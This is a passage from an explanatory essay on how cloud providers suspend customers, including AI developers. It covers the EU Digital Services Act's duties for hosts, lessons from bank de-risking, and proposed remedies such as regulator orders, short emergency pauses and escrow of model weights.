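### What Europe requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, puts some of the seven elements into law for private companies. It covers hosting, defined as storing information at a customer's request, and its preamble lists cloud computing as an example. Businesses and individuals both count as recipients of the service if they are established or located in the EU.

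The Act has stricter rules for online platforms, which store information and also spread it to the public. Under the preamble, a cloud service that merely provides the infrastructure beneath a website or app is not a platform. This leaves cloud companies with only the first two duties below:

| Duty | Cloud infrastructure | Online platform |
|---|---|---|
| Explain in the terms what the company restricts, and apply the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately | Yes | Yes |
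| Give a customer specific reasons for a suspension based on its content | Yes | Yes |
| Warn users before suspending them for frequently posting illegal content | No | Yes |
| Accept complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automated means alone | No | Yes |
| Cooperate with an independent body that settles disputes | No | Yes |

Small platforms are exempt from most of the additional duties. The dispute body's decision is not binding, so even platform users have no appeal that can force the company to restore an account.

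The statement of reasons must give the facts the company relied on, the law or contract term at issue, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The company must send it by the date the restriction starts, so the customer may not learn the reasons until it loses the service.

The duty to give reasons also applies only when the provider objects to the customer's information as illegal or contrary to the provider's terms. A bank that lost its cloud service over a stored document would be owed reasons, but one that lost it over an unpaid bill would not. It is less clear whether the duty covers cryptocurrency mining or a prohibited training run, because the provider is objecting to what the customer did with the chips. A court might treat the mining software or the model's weights as the offending information, but a provider could reasonably argue otherwise. Railway, an American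 company, probably could not have relied on the Act in any case.

In 2019 the EU gave businesses that sell through online marketplaces and app stores a stronger right, usually to 30 days' notice and reasons before the platform drops them. The regulation covered services that connect businesses with consumers, not the rental of computing power.

### Who authorised the company?

A fair suspension needs both a rule made by someone with the authority to make it and a fair procedure for applying it, and having one doesn't make up for lacking the other. Microsoft took some care in the Unit 8200 case, but no public body had asked it to decide what surveillance a state may carry out. In the Nayara case, the EU had made the rule by a lawful process, but Microsoft, by Nayara's account, applied it without notice.

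One argument for leaving the decision to companies is that a cloud provider owns its machines and the customer agreed to the terms. Another is that different companies can try different rules, whereas a government's mistake applies everywhere. A third is that companies can act faster. Thieves who mine cryptocurrency on a stolen account may need it for only a few hours, so 24 hours' notice would let them finish. During the Kiwi Farms emergency, Cloudflare judged that the police were moving too slowly.

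Liability is probably the best argument for giving providers discretion over suspensions. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal content and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability for that content. It would be unfair to punish a company for helping a dangerous customer and also forbid it to stop.

Consent is the weak part of this argument. Three companies have most of the cloud market. AWS can end a customer's contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, and Google's terms include the same right. Few customers can bargain over it.

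Supporters of public authority point out that voters can remove the people who make laws, while Cloudflare's customers could not remove Matthew Prince. A public rule also applies to every provider's customers. Under AWS's private rules, Parler could complain that Twitter had escaped the same penalty, and Amazon could face a similar complaint if it excused Anthropic. A customer can also ask a court to review a government decision under standards independent of the provider's contract. But governments don't always use their authority well, as the hasty order against Fable 5 showed.

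A provider's freedom to act should therefore depend on the kind of rule it is enforcing. It should be free to act quickly against attacks on its machines or its other customers, because it has the evidence and can usually tell within hours whether it was right. It has no such advantage in judging which AI models are too dangerous to train. It sees little of the work, may compete with the developer, and might never find out that it was wrong. For that kind of rule, a legislature should set the standard and a public body should apply it, subject to court review.

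### How banks reacted to the duty to check

Public rules can still lead private companies to make unfair decisions, as happened in banking. After HSBC agreed in 2012 to pay $1.9 billion to settle US money-laundering charges, banks had good reason to fear risky customers. Many stopped serving whole categories of them, a practice called de-risking.

In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, that it would close its account, citing the risk of financial crime in the money-transfer business. Barclays was closing the accounts of many other money-transfer firms too, and few other banks would take them. Many Somali families lived on money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil obtained a temporary injunction in London under competition law, and a settlement in 2014 gave it time to make other banking arrangements.

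In a 2015 World Bank survey, three quarters of the large international banks that responded had been cutting back the accounts through which smaller foreign banks make payments abroad. In a companion survey, 28% of money-transfer companies said they could no longer get bank accounts. Companies with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the surveys don't prove that regulation was the cause. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor. But the cost of checking a customer reduces the profit from serving it, so the two explanations overlap.

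The same calculation could apply to cloud companies. Suppose a provider earns $50,000 a year from a small AI company and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that serving it will lead to a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so the provider gains by dropping a customer that is almost certainly innocent. It would keep a developer that brings in $500 million a year even if the chance were 1 in 10, because the expected fine would be $10 million. Heavy fines could lead providers to drop small companies and keep the largest developers, the ones the rules are meant for.

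Know-your-customer rules for compute would cover far fewer customers than banking rules do, which limits this danger. The danger would grow if the threshold fell or if providers extended their checks to be safe. A legislature could reduce it by fining providers for failing to make the required checks, not for every violation a customer hides.

US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported their transactions as suspicious, so a bank that closes an account after such a report may give the customer almost no explanation. If cloud companies had to report suspicious training runs, the rules would need to limit this kind of secrecy. Otherwise a developer could lose its compute because of a report it was not allowed to know about.

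The United Kingdom has tried to improve the procedure since the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's accounts in 2023. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks and other payment companies generally have to give customers 90 days' notice before ending a contract, explain the decision, and tell them how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Exceptions include cases of suspected serious crime. The ombudsman's decisions bind the bank if the customer accepts them, but only individuals, small businesses and some charities can use the service. This would be a better model for cloud customers than the Digital Services Act, because it provides notice and an outside decision as well as reasons.

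### Remedies

A provider has many options between doing nothing and closing an account. It can ask the customer a question, refuse to rent it more machines, turn off the suspicious ones, or pause everything after giving the customer time to save its work. If Google had merely stopped Railway from renting more machines, a hidden miner could not have expanded, and Railway's customers would have noticed nothing. A person could also review an automated decision to suspend an account that many others depend on before it takes effect, though a review reserved for large accounts would not have helped SSLMate.

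For a training run, the length of a pause matters more than whether the provider gives warning. Renting 25,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $50,000 an hour. If the developer saves a copy of the model every three hours, a sudden stop loses an average of an hour and a half of work, worth $75,000. A 24-hour pause wastes $1.2 million of chip time, and if service then returned as slowly as Railway's did, the extra eight hours would waste another $400,000. Graded steps work less well when the provider can't tell which machines hold the dangerous model.

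A law could also require an order from a regulator before a provider cuts off an AI developer for breaking a safety rule. The order would make clear who authorised the decision and would bind all the developer's suppliers at once. It would also make the government responsible, so in the United States the developer would have a constitutional right to due process. As a precedent, the Digital Services Act requires a national regulator to invite comments from those affected, and allow them at least two weeks, before asking a court to block a service that persistently breaks the Act and endangers people's lives or safety. The block lasts four weeks unless the regulator extends it with the court's permission.

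A regulator's order would not have helped the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, because the customer was part of a government. A regulator can also act as hastily as a company. Issuing an order should therefore require published criteria, a technical finding that the developer can test, and a quick way to challenge the order before a judge.

Two weeks is too long to wait if a model is helping somebody attack a hospital, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies. American courts have a similar one. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A cloud provider could be allowed to suspend a developer's service on its own authority for a shorter period, say 72 hours. It would have to send written reasons within a day, and service would resume automatically after that period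 unless an independent reviewer found that the danger was real.

The reviewer would need technical staff and permission to see confidential evidence from both sides. Such a reviewer would have suited the technical dispute over Fable 5, but would be less useful for a website like Kiwi Farms, where the evidence was public and the disagreement was about how seriously to take the threats.

Liability could encourage providers to use these procedures. If they were immune when following an order but had to pay for careless mistakes when acting alone, they would have a reason to seek an order before suspending a customer. Current contracts discourage this by limiting the damages providers owe. The immunity should not extend to the government, or nobody would pay for a wrongful order.

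Customers need their data even while a dispute continues, and AWS's terms don't always give them time to retrieve it. A backup with another company kept the Australian pension fund UniSuper from losing everything in 2024, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reported. Google had deleted the fund's private cloud across two regions because Google staff had left a setting blank. A law could require providers to keep a suspended customer's data until any appeal ends, and to let the customer download it unless the download would itself cause harm.

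For an AI developer, that exception could cover the model weights, the most valuable file in the account. If a regulator has stopped a training run because the model may be dangerous, handing over the weights would let the developer continue the run elsewhere. The provider could release the ordinary business records at once and keep an encrypted copy of the weights until the reviewer decides. Someone else could hold the key, since the provider might compete with the developer.
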